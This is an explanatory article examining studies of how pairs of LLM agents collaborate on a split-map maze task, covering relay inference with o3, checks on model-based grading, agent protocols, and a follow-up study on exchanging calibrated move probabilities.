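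If the opening matters this much, it may be worth using an expensive model only there. Davidson and his co-authors call this relay inference. They had in mind a company whose agent must work with another firm's agent that runs on a cheap model. In the experiment, o3 and a weaker model exchanged two, four, six or eight messages, and then a copy of the weaker model took o3's place.

The weaker models were GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had scored 0.39 and 0.36 when paired with copies of themselves. One opening message from o3 raised both scores substantially, though the paper plots these gains without giving the values. For comparison, o3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened and stayed to the end, and Davidson and colleagues describe relay inference as closing much of the gap. Bringing o3 in late worked less well, and it struggled to rescue the game once two weak models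 had exchanged more than about four messages.

They attribute the benefit to the coordinate system and reference frame that o3's message establishes. They also note that o3 has seen only half the maze by then, so it cannot reveal the route. However, in the example they print, o3 writes out its entire half-map. A weaker model that reads this message therefore has both halves, much as in the solo test. The gain might come more from the shared map than from the shared coordinates, and the relay experiment does not separate the two.

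### Is collaboration a capability of its own?

Davidson and his co-authors argue in the preprint that current training strategies "fail to capture" collaboration, which they soften in the conference version to say that the strategies capture it insufficiently. They want developers to train models to collaborate and to test them together as well as alone. They add that the need will grow if businesses replace large general models with small specialist ones, because specialists more often face problems outside their field and need another agent's help.

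An alternative is to give agents a fixed protocol, such as Anthropic's MCP or Google's A2A, which standardise how agents exchange information. Davidson and colleagues object that nobody can write a protocol in advance for every situation agents will meet, or force other people's agents to follow it. They note in their survey of earlier work that the agent communication languages of the 1990s ran into the same problems. The argument applies to agents with different owners, since a company that runs all its own agents can impose any format it likes.

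The maze results show that solo skill does not guarantee success in a pair, but it is less clear what models lack when they fail together. GPT-5 did almost as well with a copy of itself as it did alone, and its performance barely dropped on mazes of 8×8 and 10×10 cells. General progress may therefore close the gap on this task without special training for collaboration. The 32 models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and many now have newer successors.

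Part of the drop from solo to paired performance may reflect a difference in how the tests worked. A model working alone proposed a complete route and could review it, while a pair moved one step at a time. Each agreed step took effect immediately, so the agents also had to keep track of their position over many messages. The instructions in both tests told the models that the game was timed and urged them to hurry. Haste probably does more harm in a pair, where it discourages the agents from exchanging full maps first. However, the team found that most dialogues ended within 20 to 40 short messages and that failures rarely came from the 50-turn limit, so a lack of time or memory is unlikely to explain the drop.

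The team acknowledged that mazes are a toy task. They regard the result as a lower bound and conjecture that the gap is wider in real work, though they have not yet tested this. They give the example of two coding agents that can each see only some of the files and have to agree on folder structure, package versions and naming, while also dealing with errors. That is plausible, but the gap could also be narrower in software, because code comes with file names and line numbers that both agents can already refer to, whereas the maze was deliberately designed without a common vocabulary.

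Using a model as grader was another concern, and they checked this one extensively. They had GPT-4.1 regrade up to 40 paired games from each of 15 models, then had o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade them too. Agreement on which games counted as solved was 0.87 between repeated runs of GPT-4.1 and 0.77 among the three different models, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Taking the majority verdict changed the mean score by only about 0.01. Individual verdicts were less reliable. For 29% of the successes and 5% of the failures that GPT-4.1 had recorded, at least one of the other graders gave a different verdict.

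The checks also found errors that made some pairs look worse than they were. GPT-5 sometimes wrote cells as "r1c2", which the program could not interpret, and manual inspection showed that this caused its recorded failures. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore separately, which the program counted as failure although the rules did not forbid it. Cohere's Command models tended to call out the completion phrase too early. These errors affect the ranking of particular models, and Sonnet's low score especially deserves some caution. Nothing in the grading checks suggests that these errors produced the overall gap.

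### Exchanging probabilities instead of conversation

Another group has since reused the maze to study what agents should tell each other. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) compared agents that send only their preferred move with agents that send a probability for each possible move. They hypothesized that probabilities help when they are calibrated, meaning that moves given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time.

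They first worked through a puzzle with an exact solution. Alice and Bob hold alternate bits b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, each +1 or −1, and want to predict an event whose probability is

p = ½ + α₁b₁ + α₂b₁b₂ + α₃b₁b₂b₃ + …,

where the weights α are positive and chosen so that each partial sum reveals which bits produced it. If the two take turns stating their exact probabilities, each message adds one term, and the last message equals p. If they state only their best guesses, Alice's first guess reveals b₁. As long as α₁ is larger than α₂, every later guess repeats it, and the other bits never come out. With three bits and weights of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the final guess differs from the best one a quarter of the time.

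For the maze they used GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5 and two newer models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. The agents exchanged messages about the next move for up to four rounds, and a maze counted as solved only if every move was right. Asking the models to state probabilities instead of sending plain moves improved GPT-4.1-mini's results slightly and the other three models' results not at all. Shi and colleagues then trained a small network on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities, taking the partner's previous message into account. After four rounds, the corrected probabilities at least doubled each model's success rate compared with the uncorrected ones.

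Some of that gain arises because the start is always at the top left and the goal at the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with an even split between down and right worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction was slightly better than the rule, which is modest evidence that the agents used the probabilities themselves. The method also requires labelled examples and an agreed message format, so it suits agents under common control better than the agents unfamiliar with each other that Davidson and his co-authors had in mind.

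Shi and colleagues also let GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano send their full responses, and success fell close to zero, although GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% of the mazes when it has the full map. This reproduces the collaboration gap in a newer model. But they ran this comparison only with two small models, so it does not show that probabilities work better than conversation for strong models. In the original test, two copies of GPT-5 solved 97% of their mazes by talking freely.
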